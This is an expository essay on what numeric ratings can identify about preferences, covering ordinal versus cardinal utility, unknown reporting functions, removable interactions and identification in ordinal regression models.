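# What a Single Numeric Rating Can Identify: Ordinal and Cardinal Preference Information

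## What do ordinal and cardinal mean for a rating?

A rating is a number that a person picks from a short fixed list by judgement, without counting or weighing. People rate films with stars, hotels and pains with points, and their own lives from zero to ten. On the ordinal reading, these numbers give only an order, so a film with five stars ranks above one with three, which ranks above one with two. On the cardinal reading, they also show how much more the person prefers one option to another, so the step from three stars to five is twice the step from two to three. Anyone who averages ratings assumes the cardinal reading. Plant (2020), in *A Happy Possibility About Happiness (And Other Subjective) Scales*, reports that psychologists tend to find this harmless, while economists find it highly suspect, which he traces to Lionel Robbins in the early twentieth century.

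### The rating model and identification

Let u stand for latent utility, the unobserved value that a person places on an option, and let r stand for the number the person reports. The basic model of a rating is then

r = g(u),

where g is the reporting function, which turns latent utility into a reported number (some authors call it a link function). The model assumes that g is increasing, in the sense that more utility never brings a lower number. With a slider, g can be a smooth curve. With stars or whole points it is a staircase. Plant's example is a person who feels 7.4 out of 10, has only whole numbers to choose from, and says 7. Each stair begins at a threshold, a point on the latent scale at which the reported category changes.

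An observer sees r but not u or g. Suppose a viewer gives films A, B and C two, three and five stars. Their utilities might be 20, 30 and 50, with the viewer moving up a star at 15, 25, 35 and 45. They might instead be 20, 45 and 50, with thresholds at 15, 40, 47 and 49. Both explanations produce the same stars, but the utility gap between B and C is twice the gap between A and B in the first and one fifth of it in the second.

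Econometricians call this an identification problem. Dufour and Hsiao (2006), in *Identification*, call two structures observationally equivalent if they imply the same distribution of the data. A quantity computed from the parameters is identifiable if it has the same value in all observationally equivalent structures. For a rating, a structure is a set of utilities together with a reporting function. The viewer's stars therefore identify the order of the three films, which is the same under both explanations, but not the ratio of the two gaps. More stars of the same kind would not identify the ratio, because identification concerns what unlimited data would determine, given the stated assumptions. Lewbel (2019), in *The Identification Zoo*, counts more than two dozen terms for identification in econometrics, but unique determination is the sense that matters most for ratings.

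An invariance is a change to a model's parameters that leaves every prediction about the data the same. If we apply the same strictly increasing function to the viewer's utilities and the thresholds, the star ratings don't change. The ratings therefore cannot identify anything that such a transformation alters.

### Scales and their permitted transformations

The practice of classifying scales by how far their values can be transformed while still serving their purpose comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens. He proposed it in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), after a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had argued for seven years over whether human sensation can be measured. The committee's nineteen members ended about as divided as they began, and Stevens thought their real dispute was over the word "measurement".

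| Scale | Permitted change | What survives | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any one-to-one relabelling | Same or different | Numbers on football players |
| Ordinal | Any strictly increasing function | Order | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | Positive affine transformation: x becomes a + bx, with b above zero | Order and ratios of differences | Celsius and Fahrenheit |
| Ratio | Multiplication by a positive constant | All of these, and ratios of the values themselves | Length, weight |

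Celsius and Fahrenheit are interval scales. Readings of 10, 20 and 40 degrees Celsius are 50, 68 and 104 degrees Fahrenheit. The second gap is twice the first on both scales (20 against 10, and 36 against 18), because subtracting one reading from another removes the constant a, and dividing one gap by the other removes the unit b. Ratios of the readings themselves depend on the scale, since 40 is twice 20 but 104 is not twice 68. The zero point is a convention on both scales, so "twice as hot" has no meaning on either.

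Ordinal information is what stays the same under every strictly increasing transformation of utility. Cardinal information about utility differences stays the same only under positive affine transformations. Measuring the intensity of a preference requires an interval scale, but not a true zero.

Stevens thought that most of the scales psychologists used widely were ordinal. He wrote that, strictly, means and standard deviations should not be used with these scales, but he declined to ban a practice that often led to fruitful results. He warned only that such statistics are in error to the extent that successive intervals are unequal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives the example closest to ratings: when people mark their agreement with a statement from 1 to 7, there is no obvious reason why the steps from 5 to 6 and from 6 to 7 should be equal increments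 of opinion. The even spacing of the numerals is not evidence that they are, since numerals are evenly spaced on any scale. Rounding aside, r is an interval measure of u only if g is a straight line, and Stevens's table does not help determine whether it is.

### What intensity could consist in

Stevens noted that equal volumes of expansion in mercury mark off equal intervals of temperature. Measuring preference in this way requires a similar method for identifying equal intervals. The oldest candidate is a judgement comparing two changes, such as "passing from x to w would please me more than passing from z to y." Vilfredo Pareto, the founder of ordinal utility theory, considered such comparisons in 1909 but set them aside as too imprecise for science. Later economists took them up again, and their discussion peaked between 1934 and 1938. In *How cardinal utility entered economic analysis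 during the Ordinal Revolution*, Moscati argues, contrary to popular histories, that cardinal utility in its modern sense grew out of this discussion.

Alt (1936), in *Über die Meßbarkeit des Nutzens* ("On the Measurability of Utility"), set down seven postulates that the comparisons would have to satisfy to yield numbers. A person can order any two bundles of goods, and can also order the transitions between any two pairs of bundles. The remaining postulates require, for instance, that these orderings be transitive and agree with each other, and that gains add up: if x to y is a larger gain than x′ to y′, and y to z is at least as large as y′ to z′, then x to z is larger than x′ to z′. A continuity condition rules out sudden jumps, and another condition ensures that enough equal steps will cover any distance.

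We can then construct the numbers by giving a less preferred bundle utility 0 and a more preferred one utility 1. We assign ½ to a bundle if the transition from the lower bundle to it equals the transition from it to the higher one. We find bundles for ¼ and ¾ in the same way, continue in equal steps beyond 1 where such bundles exist, and determine the utility of every remaining bundle by narrowing the range between numbered bundles above and below it. Alt proved that any other function whose differences represent the same comparisons is a positive affine transformation of this one. Only the choice of the first two bundles is arbitrary, like the choice of two fixed points on a thermometer.

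He did not claim that anyone's preferences satisfy the postulates. He thought exchanges show how a person orders bundles. The central open question was still whether experience could ever show how a person orders transitions, and he hoped for a positive answer soon.

Suppes and Winet (1955), in *An Axiomatization of Utility Based on the Notion of Utility Differences*, proposed a way to get that ordering from choices. An experimenter gives a housewife a toaster and a waxer, then offers her a choice of trades: the toaster for a waffle iron, or the waxer for a blender. If she trades the toaster, the utility difference between waffle iron and toaster is presumably at least as great as the difference between blender and waxer. The inference assumes that the appliances neither complement nor compete with each other, since she is in effect choosing between two pairs of goods. Suppes and Winet regarded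 this assumption as a hypothesis the experiment itself could test.

They also conceded that six appliances are too few to satisfy their axioms, which require a midpoint between any two options. This matters because an ordering of differences alone does not determine numbers. If a viewer says only that the step from B to C is larger than the step from A to B, the ratio of the larger step to the smaller could be anything above one. *Intensinist Social Welfare and Ordinal Intensity-Efficient Allocations* (2020) accordingly treats such orderings as a third kind of information, alongside the purely ordinal and the cardinal.

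Choices under risk offer another possible measure of intensity. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that a person whose preferences among lotteries obey certain axioms ranks the lotteries by expected utility, the probability-weighted average of u over the outcomes. In that formula, u is unique up to positive affine transformations, and a preference between two even gambles puts two utility differences in order, so researchers have used gambles to measure intensity. Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, follow an older objection by Luce and Raiffa and argue that these differences need not measure strength of preference, because the axioms concern attitudes to risk. Someone who takes a safe 50 dollars over an even chance of 100 may care little about the second 50, or may simply dislike gambling. The expected-utility inequality can be rearranged into an inequality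 of utility differences, but the algebra does not give those differences a meaning that the axioms lack.

### Absolute and relative cardinality

Baccelli and Mongin also distinguish two senses of "cardinal". A utility function is absolutely cardinal if it is unique up to positive affine transformations without further conditions, and relatively cardinal if it has this uniqueness only for a given format of representation. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's u is relatively cardinal because it has this uniqueness only if we choose to write the representation as an expectation. Other formats represent the same preferences. For example, the exponential of expected utility ranks all lotteries just as expected utility does.

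The same holds for preference differences. Suppose that u takes the values 0, 1 and 3 for films A, B and C, and that its differences correctly order a viewer's preference differences. Let v be the exponential of u, which is about 1, 2.7 and 20.1 for the same films. One difference in u is larger than another exactly when the corresponding ratio in v is larger, so the ratios in v record all the same judgements. Yet the gap from B to C is twice the gap from A to B in u, and about ten times as large in v.

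Baccelli and Mongin do not think this undermines preference differences, since a function can represent them without being absolutely cardinal. They think an absolutely cardinal utility would have the more respectable standing of temperature, but they doubt that decision theory will ever reach it. The contrast is perhaps less sharp than they suggest, because on Stevens's account equal degrees of temperature also depend on a choice to use equal volumes of expansion. Still, anyone who says that C beats B by twice as much as B beats A has already chosen differences as the format for representing preferences.

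### Ordinalism and the replies to it

Pareto's successors, John Hicks among them, found that the theory of consumer demand needs only a ranking of baskets of goods. Economists came to regard anything beyond the ranking as surplus, and then as meaningless. Baccelli and Mongin break the resulting doctrine, ordinalism, into three tenets:

1. Utility functions are merely a formal representation of preferences.
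2. Preferences merely order the options.
3. Choices merely inform an observer about that order.

The usual argument for ordinal utility relies only on the representational view of utility. Baccelli and Mongin point out that it also requires preferences to contain nothing but an order, a separate assumption that a critic can reject. The economist Oskar Lange, whose 1934 article prompted Alt's, in effect rejected it and relied on introspection to compare transitions. R. G. D. Allen replied in 1935 that nobody could express such comparisons in acts of choice. Suppes went further than Lange and argued that choices can show more than an order, which the appliances example was meant to demonstrate. He and Winet also considered introspection acceptable, at least in fields such as welfare economics.

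A stricter ordinalist would reject all of this. In the Mises Institute's *Utility Theory*, Murray Rothbard argues that psychological magnitudes can't be measured because they have no objectively extensive unit, and that an actual choice can show only that a person prefers one alternative to another. The demand for an extensive unit seems too strong. Stevens had already argued that measurement doesn't have to rest on laying things end to end, and Alt's construction doesn't require it. The claim about choice is harder to dismiss. Baccelli and Mongin examine the three settings in which Suppes looked for utility differences (gambles, choices that vary from one occasion to the next, and exchanges under certainty) and find that only the exchanges yield both a genuine choice and a genuine preference difference. Even there, to compare changes for the worse, an experimenter must either force the subject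 to trade or infer the answer from the reverse trades. In 1965, Suppes and Duncan Luce still knew of no experiment that had tried the method.

Ordinalists also understate what order alone can establish. *Ordinal utility differences* (Baccelli, 2023) shows that a ranking already settles some comparisons of differences. If a person prefers C to B and B to A, then the step from A to C is at least as large as the step from A to B under any increasing transformation of utility. The ranking does not settle comparisons between differences that lie end to end, like A to B and B to C, or that partly overlap. Of the 24 strict rankings of four options, 8 leave the comparison between two given pairs undecided. The two explanations of the viewer's stars fit this pattern, since both place C further from A than B is but differ on whether B is nearer to A or to C.

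### Two separate doubts

Someone may doubt the cardinal reading of a rating for either of two reasons. The first is that intensity does not exist. On this view, people have only an order of preference, or feelings that don't come in units, so the question of how large a difference is has no answer. Plant calls the missing property phenomenal cardinality, and in the rating model this is a doubt about u. The second is that intensity exists but the rating fails to reveal it, because people use the scale unevenly or in different ways. This is a doubt about g, and Plant takes it to be the main concern.

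Plant objects to both, observing that people answer questions about their happiness about as readily as questions about their marital status, and that the answers vary in sensible ways with income and partnership. He argues that if respondents thought the numbers contained no magnitudes, they would choose arbitrarily, and many would not answer. But we would expect both findings on the ordinal reading too. A person who has only an order to report can still readily give better things higher numbers, and the answers will still rise with income if richer people tend to be happier.

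Star ratings may not show how strongly a viewer prefers one film to another, even when that strength is well defined. A viewer could satisfy all of Alt's postulates and still set the thresholds for three, four and five stars so close together that a trivial improvement adds two stars. Nobody could then infer the strength of the preference from the stars without knowing the thresholds.

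## What do one person's ratings show if nobody knows how that person uses the scale?

Suppose that a person's preferences have intensity and that only the reporting function g is in doubt. In the simplest case, one person rates without error, so the same utility always brings the same number. *On the Curvature of the Reporting Function* (Oswald, 2008), which seems to have introduced the term "reporting function" into economics, starts from the same case. Random error and differences between people add further problems, but even without them, the ratings can't identify the gaps between utilities.

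### The proof

Let the person have utilities u and reporting function g, so that each rating is r = g(u). Take any strictly increasing function h. Now consider a rival account of the same person, with utilities v = h(u) and reporting function k = g∘h⁻¹, which means that k first undoes h and then applies g. For every option,

k(v) = g(h⁻¹(h(u))) = g(u) = r.

The inverse h⁻¹ exists because h is strictly increasing and so never sends two different utilities to the same value, and k is increasing because h⁻¹ and g both are. The rival account therefore meets every condition of the model and gives the same ratings as the original, both for the options the person has rated and for any they might rate later.

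If two sets of utilities rank a finite list of options in the same order, an increasing function h maps one to the other. Plotting one set against the other and joining the dots gives such a function. So if a person rates every option differently, the ratings fit every set of utilities that ranks the options in the same order, and no others.

### Three answers with two, four and five stars

A person reads three answers to a question and gives A two stars, B four and C five. These ratings fit utilities of (0, 1, 10) for A, B and C, with thresholds of −1, ⅓, ⅔ and 5.5 for the second, third, fourth and fifth stars. They also fit utilities of (0, 9, 10), with thresholds of −9, 3, 6 and 9.5. The function h converts the first set of utilities and thresholds into the second by multiplying values up to 1 by nine and shrinking distances beyond 1 to a ninth.

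The two accounts can lead to different choices. Suppose the person ranks gambles by expected utility and can either keep B or toss a coin for A or C. The coin toss is worth 5 under both accounts, so the person should toss the coin if B is worth 1 and keep B if it is worth 9. A friend choosing for this person from the stars alone could not tell which to do.

Comparing average stars gives a result that depends on the numbers assigned to the ranks. Two and five average 3.5, which is less than B's four, but other numbers in the same order could reverse this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* has a similar case, in which an even chance of ordinal utilities 2 and 4 averages 3 and an even chance of 0 and 5 averages 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order but raises the second gamble's average to 5, above the first's.

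| Question | Utilities (0, 1, 10) | Utilities (0, 9, 10) | Do the stars settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which answer is best? | C | C | Yes |
| Is B better than A? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Which step is larger, A to B or B to C? | B to C, nine times | A to B, nine times | No |
| B, or an even chance of A or C? | The even chance | B | No |
| Which has the larger total, two answers like B or one each like A and C? | A and C, 10 against 2 | Two like B, 18 against 10 | No |

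### What an unknown reporting function leaves intact

If C has more stars than B, the person prefers C, because an increasing g could not have given B fewer stars if B were at least as good. So if one answer is rated above all the others, it is the person's favourite among those rated, however oddly he or she uses the scale. This assumes only that a higher utility never leads to a lower report, which Goff (2022) calls "weak honesty" in *Causal identification with subjective outcomes*. A person may still have favourite numbers or avoid the extreme ones.

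The direction of an influence survives too. Oswald's example is income. If utility depends on income y, the reported number is R(y) = g(u(y)), and on a smooth scale its slope is

R′(y) = g′(u) · u′(y).

Since g′ is positive, reports that rise with income mean that utility rises with income.

Ratings can also identify some rates of exchange. If utility depends on income and hours of free time, the effect of a little more income on the report, divided by the effect of a little more free time, equals the same ratio for utility, because g′ appears in both effects and cancels. Oswald mentions this in a footnote, thinking of courts that need to decide how much money compensates for an injury. This is consistent with the proof, because how much income makes up for a lost hour depends on which combinations the person ranks as equal, which is ordinal information. The cancellation requires small changes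 from the same starting point. If we compare a large change with a small one, g may be steep over part of the large change and flat over the rest, so the unknown gaps affect the ratio again.

Diminishing returns do not survive. Differentiating once more gives

R″(y) = g″(u) · u′(y)² + g′(u) · u″(y).

Reports that level off as income grows have a negative R″. The cause may be a negative u″, in which case extra income adds less and less happiness. But the first term can make R″ negative even if u″ is zero. Oswald imagines someone for whom each extra pound adds the same happiness, but who is reluctant to approach the top of the scale. This person's reports would level off even though their happiness keeps rising at the same rate. Oswald was criticizing the claim, by then common in happiness research, that surveys had established the diminishing marginal utility of income, when they had established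 it only for reported happiness. The early neoclassical economists had built their theory of demand on decreasing marginal utility. Baccelli and Mongin point out that this idea can be stated only if utility numbers represent more than an order.

### Coarse and fine scales

Equal ratings on a coarse scale show only that two utilities lie between the same two thresholds, not that the person is indifferent. Star ratings can therefore lose part of the person's preference order, as well as the sizes of the gaps. Under the thresholds given above for (0, 1, 10), a fourth answer with utility 5 would receive the same four stars as B, although the person likes it much better.

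A 100-point scale recovers much of the preference information lost when answers tie on stars. The person might now give B 74 points and the fourth answer 79, which shows that the person prefers the fourth answer to B, but not by how much. The proof holds for any number of categories, and h can shift 99 thresholds as easily as four. A five-point difference near the top of the scale may therefore represent a larger difference in utility than a thirty-point difference in the middle.

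Goff separates the two losses by imagining that people could mark any point on a continuous line. This removes the loss from rounding, but the same change in utility still changes the report more where the reporting function is steep than where it is flat. Oswald likewise notes that his problem would persist even if people reported exact real numbers.

In practice, rounding to whole numbers may matter little. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, collected both discrete and continuous measures of life satisfaction, and the two gave nearly identical regression coefficients. But this isn't evidence that the points are evenly spaced, since the same person could use both scales unevenly in the same way.

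### Interactions that disappear

Researchers often want to know whether two factors interact, meaning that one matters more when the other is present. Suppose a person rates four answers, one for each combination of clear or muddled and with or without sources.

| | Stars, no sources | Stars, sources | Utility, no sources | Utility, sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muddled | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Clear | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 |

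Sources raise a muddled answer's rating by one star and a clear answer's by two, so the person seems to care more about sources when the writing is clear. In the utilities on the right, sources add one in both rows, so there is no interaction. Both halves of the table rank the answers in the same order, so a suitable g connects them. Utilities of 0, 3, 4 and 5 also fit the stars, but with these values sources add three to a muddled answer and only one to a clear one.

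If sources improve both clear and unclear answers, and clarity helps with or without sources, we can always choose utilities that preserve the person's ranking and make sources add the same amount to clear and unclear answers. The worst answer gets utility 0, the two middle answers get p and q in the order the person ranked them, and the best gets p + q.

If adding sources raises a person's rating of a clear answer from three stars to five but lowers their rating of a muddled one from two to one, then sources increase the person's utility for the clear answer and reduce it for the muddled one. No increasing transformation of the ratings can make a gain equal to a loss, so this interaction comes from the person's preferences and not from how they use the scale.

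Loftus (1978) made this point about memory experiments in *On interpretation of interactions*. Suppose the share of words people recall falls faster in one condition than in another. Loftus drew four increasing curves that might relate the quality of a memory to the chance of recall. When forgetting was measured by memory quality instead of recall, the difference between the conditions remained under two of the curves, disappeared under one and reversed under the other.

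Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, borrow an example from driving. On a 100 km trip, going from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, but going from 60 to 70 saves only about 14, so equal increases in speed can save different amounts of time.

Wagenmakers and colleagues also showed made-up results to 100 people, mostly psychology students and faculty, and only four recognised that an interaction was removable. The researchers classified four of 66 significant two-by-two interactions in the 2008 volume of *Psychology and Aging* as nonremovable.

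They treat separately the case where one factor has no effect at all in one of the rows. Every strictly increasing transformation preserves an exact tie, so such an interaction is strictly nonremovable, but data can rarely establish that two values are exactly equal. Star ratings can also show a tie where there is a small effect. If a muddled answer gets one star with or without sources, the sources may still have improved it, but by too little to earn a second star. The interaction may then be removable.

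In larger designs, order alone can rule out additivity in more cases. Suppose one factor has levels a, b and c, the other has levels p, q and r, and their effects add. If r with b scores higher than q with c, and q with a scores higher than p with b, then r with a must score higher than p with c. This follows from adding the two inequalities and cancelling b and q. Loftus gives invented recall rates that meet both conditions (0.70 against 0.65, and 0.45 against 0.35) but violate the conclusion (0.50 against 0.55). No increasing transformation can make the factors additive in these data, even though the data contain no crossover.

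### Linear and concave reporting functions

The proof treats every increasing g as equally possible. Kaiser and Lepinteur doubt that we should, since very uneven uses of a scale seem less plausible than mildly uneven ones, and their experiments suggest that people depart only mildly from even spacing. Any restriction on g makes ratings more informative because it excludes some rival accounts.

If g is a straight line, the gaps in the ratings are proportional to the gaps in utility. B is rated two stars above A and C three stars above A, so B's utility is two thirds of the way from A's to C's, and B is better than the coin toss between A and C. This rules out the utilities (0, 1, 10) and (0, 9, 10). Any diminishing returns or interactions in the ratings are then also present in utility.

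With whole stars, however, g is a step function, and Goff notes that it comes closest to a straight line when its thresholds are equally spaced. Suppose that each rating covers one unit of utility, so that A lies between 1.5 and 2.5, B between 3.5 and 4.5, and C between 4.5 and 5.5. B can then lie anywhere from a third of the way to almost all the way from A to C, so the ratings no longer settle whether the person prefers B to the coin toss. On a 100-point scale with equally spaced thresholds, ratings of 40, 80 and 100 would place B between 65 and 68 per cent of the way from A to C. A fine scale therefore helps to measure intensity, but only for someone who already knows how the thresholds are spaced.

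Often we may know only that g is concave, meaning that it flattens towards the top, as it would for a person who grows more sparing with each further point. Rounding aside, a concave curve never runs below the straight line between two of its points, so

(u(B) − u(A)) / (u(C) − u(A)) ≤ (4 − 2) / (5 − 2) = ⅔.

This excludes (0, 9, 10) but not (0, 1, 10), and the choice involving the coin toss is still unsettled. Ratings of 2, 3 and 5 would have settled it, because B could then be at most a third of the way from the lowest value to the highest.

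Knowing that g is concave also makes some interactions interpretable. In the table above, sources add two stars to a clear answer and one to a muddled one. A star near the top represents at least as much utility as a star lower down, so sources must add at least twice as much utility to the clear answer. If sources had instead raised muddled answers from one star to three and clear ones from four to five, the smaller gain at the top might be due to g alone. Loftus finds that, in general, a concave function lets us interpret effects that grow towards the top of the scale but not effects that shrink. Knowing that g is S-shaped (steeper in the middle than at either end) helps no more with interpreting interactions than knowing only that it increases.

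## Can ordinal regression recover the distances between utilities?

So far, the person has always given the same utility the same number. Real raters are inconsistent and may give the same answer four stars on Monday and three on Friday. Ordinal regression uses this inconsistency to estimate distances. If one answer gets at least four stars half the time and another almost always does, the model places the second further above the threshold for the fourth star and uses the two frequencies to calculate how much further.

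### The model

Suppose that on each occasion the person reacts to u + ε, where ε is a random error with noise distribution F, so F(x) is the probability that the error is at most x. Let τₖ be the threshold between k stars and k + 1. The person gives k stars or fewer exactly when u + ε ≤ τₖ, which is the same as ε ≤ τₖ − u. Therefore

P(r ≤ k) = F(τₖ − u),

and the probability of exactly k stars is F(τₖ − u) − F(τₖ₋₁ − u). Ordered logit takes F to be the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Ordered probit takes it to be the standard normal distribution.

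*Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (Syiem and Velloso, 2026) shows how to derive thresholds from the share of each rating. If 10 per cent of an option's ratings are ones and 15 per cent are twos, the first two thresholds are −1.28 and −0.67, because a standard normal variable falls below those values with probabilities 0.10 and 0.25. If a second option's utility is half a unit lower, the thresholds stay the same and the share of ones rises to about 22 per cent. Software instead starts with the two sets of ratings and estimates the thresholds and the half-unit difference together.

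Syiem and Velloso found only ten uses of ordinal regression in 94 papers from the main human-computer interaction conference in 2024. Of the 527 significance tests they could classify, 319 relied on arithmetic with the raw ratings, which can reverse the order of two groups' averages. Ordinal regression does not assume that the stars are evenly spaced, but the distances it estimates depend on other assumptions.

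### Three changes that leave the probabilities alone

If we add the same constant to every utility and every threshold, each difference τₖ − u stays the same, and so does every probability. *Clustering Longitudinal Ordinal Data via Finite Mixture of Matrix-Variate Distributions* (2024) gives an example with two categories and a normal latent variable of variance 1. A mean of 1.5 with a threshold at 1.5 produces the same data as a mean of 0 with a threshold at 0. Because the data can't determine this constant, researchers fix it by setting one utility or one threshold to zero.

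Multiplying all utilities, thresholds and errors by the same positive number also leaves the ratings unchanged, because u + ε still crosses the same thresholds. Researchers choose a scale by fixing the standard deviation of the errors. Ordered probit sets it to 1 and ordered logit to about 1.81, which is one reason the same data give larger estimates in logit than in probit.

Fixing two thresholds removes both freedoms at once. Merkle, Winter and Fitzsimmons (2025), in *Identification and Scaling of Latent Variables in Ordinal Factor Analysis*, propose putting the lowest threshold at 1.5 and the highest at half a point below the top category, so that latent values read like ratings. On a five-star scale, a latent value x becomes

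1.5 + 3(x − τ₁)/(τ₄ − τ₁).

Thresholds of −2, −1, 0 and 4 then become 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 4.5. The last interval is still four times as long as each of the others. The new scale is easier to read, but it fits the data equally well and adds no information about distances.

Merkle and colleagues also consider a much stricter model, in which all thresholds are evenly spaced and all questions are interchangeable. In that model, the estimated latent values are close to people's plain average ratings, except when people use the ends of the scale. But assuming even spacing does more than set the units, because a person's thresholds may be uneven.

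The remaining freedom is harder to remove. Applying any strictly increasing function h to the whole latent scale, errors included, also leaves every probability unchanged, because the person gives k stars or fewer when u + ε ≤ τₖ, which happens exactly when h(u + ε) ≤ h(τₖ). Suppose three answers have utilities 0, 1 and 2, with thresholds at 0 and 1 and the same noise for each answer. If h is the exponential function, the utilities become 1, 2.7 and 7.4 and the thresholds become 1 and 2.7. The error now multiplies utility instead of adding to it, so the noise is larger for better answers. The gap between the second and third answers equals the gap between the first and second on the original scale, but is 2.7 times as large on the new one.

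Researchers cannot use normalisation to decide between these two accounts, so they usually assume that the noise has the same distribution for every option, which excludes the second account. Unlike setting a threshold to zero, this assumption can be false. A person may waver more over long answers than short ones, or over excellent answers than mediocre ones.

The model also does not determine where the noise comes from. *Identifying causal effects with subjective ordinal outcomes* (2022) notes that when errors are additive in utility, whether to treat them as random errors or as random movements of the thresholds is a matter of normalisation. A person whose liking for an answer varies with their mood produces the same ratings as one whose liking is constant but whose standards vary.

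### Three answers and four noise distributions

Suppose answers A, B and C get at least four stars with probabilities 0.50, 0.73 and 0.88. Let d = u − τ₃ be the distance of an answer's utility above the threshold for the fourth star. The table shows the gaps in d between the answers under four common forms of F, each with its own conventional unit.

| Assumed form | Probability of at least four stars | Gap from A to B | Gap from B to C | Second gap divided by first |
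|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ) | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Normal | Φ(d), the normal distribution function | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| Complementary log-log | 1 − exp(−eᵈ) | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| Log-log | exp(−e⁻ᵈ) | 0.79 | 0.90 | 1.14 |

Large errors are more often upward than downward under the complementary log-log form, and more often downward under the log-log form. All four forms reproduce the three probabilities exactly, so more ratings of these answers against this threshold would not help us choose between them. If F can be any increasing curve, any three utilities in the right order fit the data, because we can always draw an increasing curve through three rising points. With one threshold and an unknown F, we can therefore learn only the order of the answers from the probabilities.

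Syiem and Velloso observe that the normal and logistic forms often give similar estimates and fit about equally well. In this example, their ratios differ by about 8 per cent, but the difference grows for extreme probabilities. If three answers reach four stars with probabilities 0.50, 0.99 and 0.999, the second gap is half the first under the logistic form and a third of it under the normal form. When the two forms fit about equally well, the data give little basis for choosing between them, and therefore for deciding which gaps are right.

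Even when F is known, the model measures distances in units of noise. With logistic noise, a gap of one unit raises the probability of four stars from 0.50 to 0.73. If the person starts to read more carefully and the errors halve, the three probabilities become about 0.50, 0.88 and 0.98, and the estimated gaps double although the person's utilities haven't changed. The ratio of the gaps stays the same as long as the errors halve for every answer. If C's ratings alone are twice as noisy as the others', C must lie twice as far above the threshold to reach a probability of 0.88, and the true gap from B to C is three times the gap from A to B.

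### What a second threshold adds

Now suppose that we also know how often each answer gets five stars.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least four stars | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Five stars | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 |

B gets five stars as often as A gets at least four. If both answers have the same noise, B must lie as far above the upper threshold as A lies above the lower one, so the gap from A to B equals the distance between the thresholds. C gets five stars as often as B gets at least four, so the gap from B to C is the same size. This holds for any strictly increasing F that is the same for every answer.

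The table also counts against the skewed forms. Under the complementary log-log form, the distance between the two thresholds would have to be 0.79 to explain A's ratings but 0.64 to explain B's. This distance serves as a common unit for comparing different pairs of answers. Equal transitions have the same role in Alt's construction of utility, except that here we infer equality from matching probabilities instead of from the person's judgement.

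Without exact matches, we get inequalities. If B got five stars with probability 0.55 and C with probability 0.70, the gap from A to B would be larger than the distance between the thresholds, and the gap from B to C would be smaller. We would know that the gap from A to B is the larger of the two, but not by how much.

A second threshold can also show that an assumption is wrong, although it may not show which one. Suppose that C gets five stars with probability 0.82 instead of 0.73. Two explanations fit the table, on a scale where A's utility is 0 and B's is 1. If F is still logistic but C's ratings are twice as noisy, C's utility is about 4. If the noise is equal but F has a thicker tail, C's utility could be anything above 2.

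A researcher who assumes a shape for F can estimate how the size of the noise varies. *Analyzing Subjective Well-Being Data with Misclassification* (2019) does this for life satisfaction, using an ordered probit whose noise varies in size with people's characteristics. After the usual normalisations, the probabilities of the two lowest categories are enough to identify this relationship, however many categories the scale has.

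### Covariates that vary continuously

Exact matches are unlikely among a handful of answers, but they are easy to find if utility depends on something that varies continuously, such as income. Suppose that people rate their lives from 0 to 10, and that those earning 30,000 report at least 8 as often as those earning 20,000 report at least 7. Suppose the same is true of people earning 90,000 and 60,000. If noise is equal at all incomes, the step from 20,000 to 30,000 adds as much utility as the step from 60,000 to 90,000, since both equal the distance between the same two thresholds. An extra 10,000 therefore adds more utility for the poorer group. Oswald had shown that reported happiness alone cannot establish such diminishing returns. The conclusion here also depends on the equal-noise assumption, which is strong for survey data because "noise" then includes all the differences between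 people with the same income.

To identify the distance between two thresholds, the covariates must move utility far enough that one option clears the upper threshold as often as another clears the lower one. *Multivariate Ordered Discrete Response Models with Lattice Structures* (Komarova and Matcham, 2025) gives an example with three response categories and thresholds two units apart. If the covariates move utility by at most 0.75 in either direction, even the best option clears the upper threshold less often than the worst option clears the lower one, so the data do not identify the distance. When one covariate ranges four times as widely, some of these probabilities match and the distance is identified. Recovering all of F requires still more variation, because the observed probabilities must together cover the full range from 0 to 1.

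Even in the narrow case, Komarova and Matcham can identify the relative effects of the covariates. These are rates of exchange between covariates, which we can learn from ratings without any cardinal information. Their model also assumes that utility is a weighted sum of the covariates. With a single threshold and an unknown F, this assumption alone makes equal steps in income count as equal steps in utility.

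With a continuous slider, we can recover the entire reporting function. Let Λ be the inverse of the reporting function, which turns a mark y on the slider back into a latent value, and let m(x) be the utility of an option with feature x. Then

P(r ≤ y | x) = F(Λ(y) − m(x)).

Linton, Sperlich and Van Keilegom (2008), in *Estimation of a semiparametric transformation model*, explain how to identify all three functions at once. The slope of this probability in y is f · Λ′(y), where f is the density of the noise at that point, and its slope in x is −f · m′(x). Dividing the first by the second gives

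−Λ′(y)/m′(x),

from which the unknown f has cancelled. Suppose that a rival account, with functions Λ* and m*, gives the same probabilities. It must give the same ratio, so Λ*′(y)/Λ′(y) = m*′(x)/m′(x). The left side depends only on y and the right side only on x, so both must equal some constant b. The rival's utilities are therefore a positive affine transformation of the original ones.

Linton and colleagues credit this result to Ekeland, Heckman and Nesheim (2004), who built on Joel Horowitz's 1996 work on the case where m is linear. Geert Ridder had proved a closely related result in 1990 for models of the duration of spells such as unemployment. The 2004 result does not contradict the proof that a consistent person's ratings can never reveal gaps in utility, because in that proof h could stretch the latent scale freely. Here, stretching the scale would usually make the noise unequal,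 which the model rules out.

*Identification in a Fully Nonparametric Transformation Model with Heteroscedasticity* (Kloodt, 2020) weakens the requirement. The size of the noise may vary with the covariates in an unknown way, and the data still identify the transformation if the noise keeps the same shape and some technical assumptions hold. So the gaps could still be recovered even if excellent answers had noisier ratings than poor ones. The technical assumptions are needed because exponentiating a scale with equal noise also produces noise that differs between answers only in size. One condition that rules out the exponentiated scale is that errors can be arbitrarily large in both directions, since exponentiated values never fall below zero.

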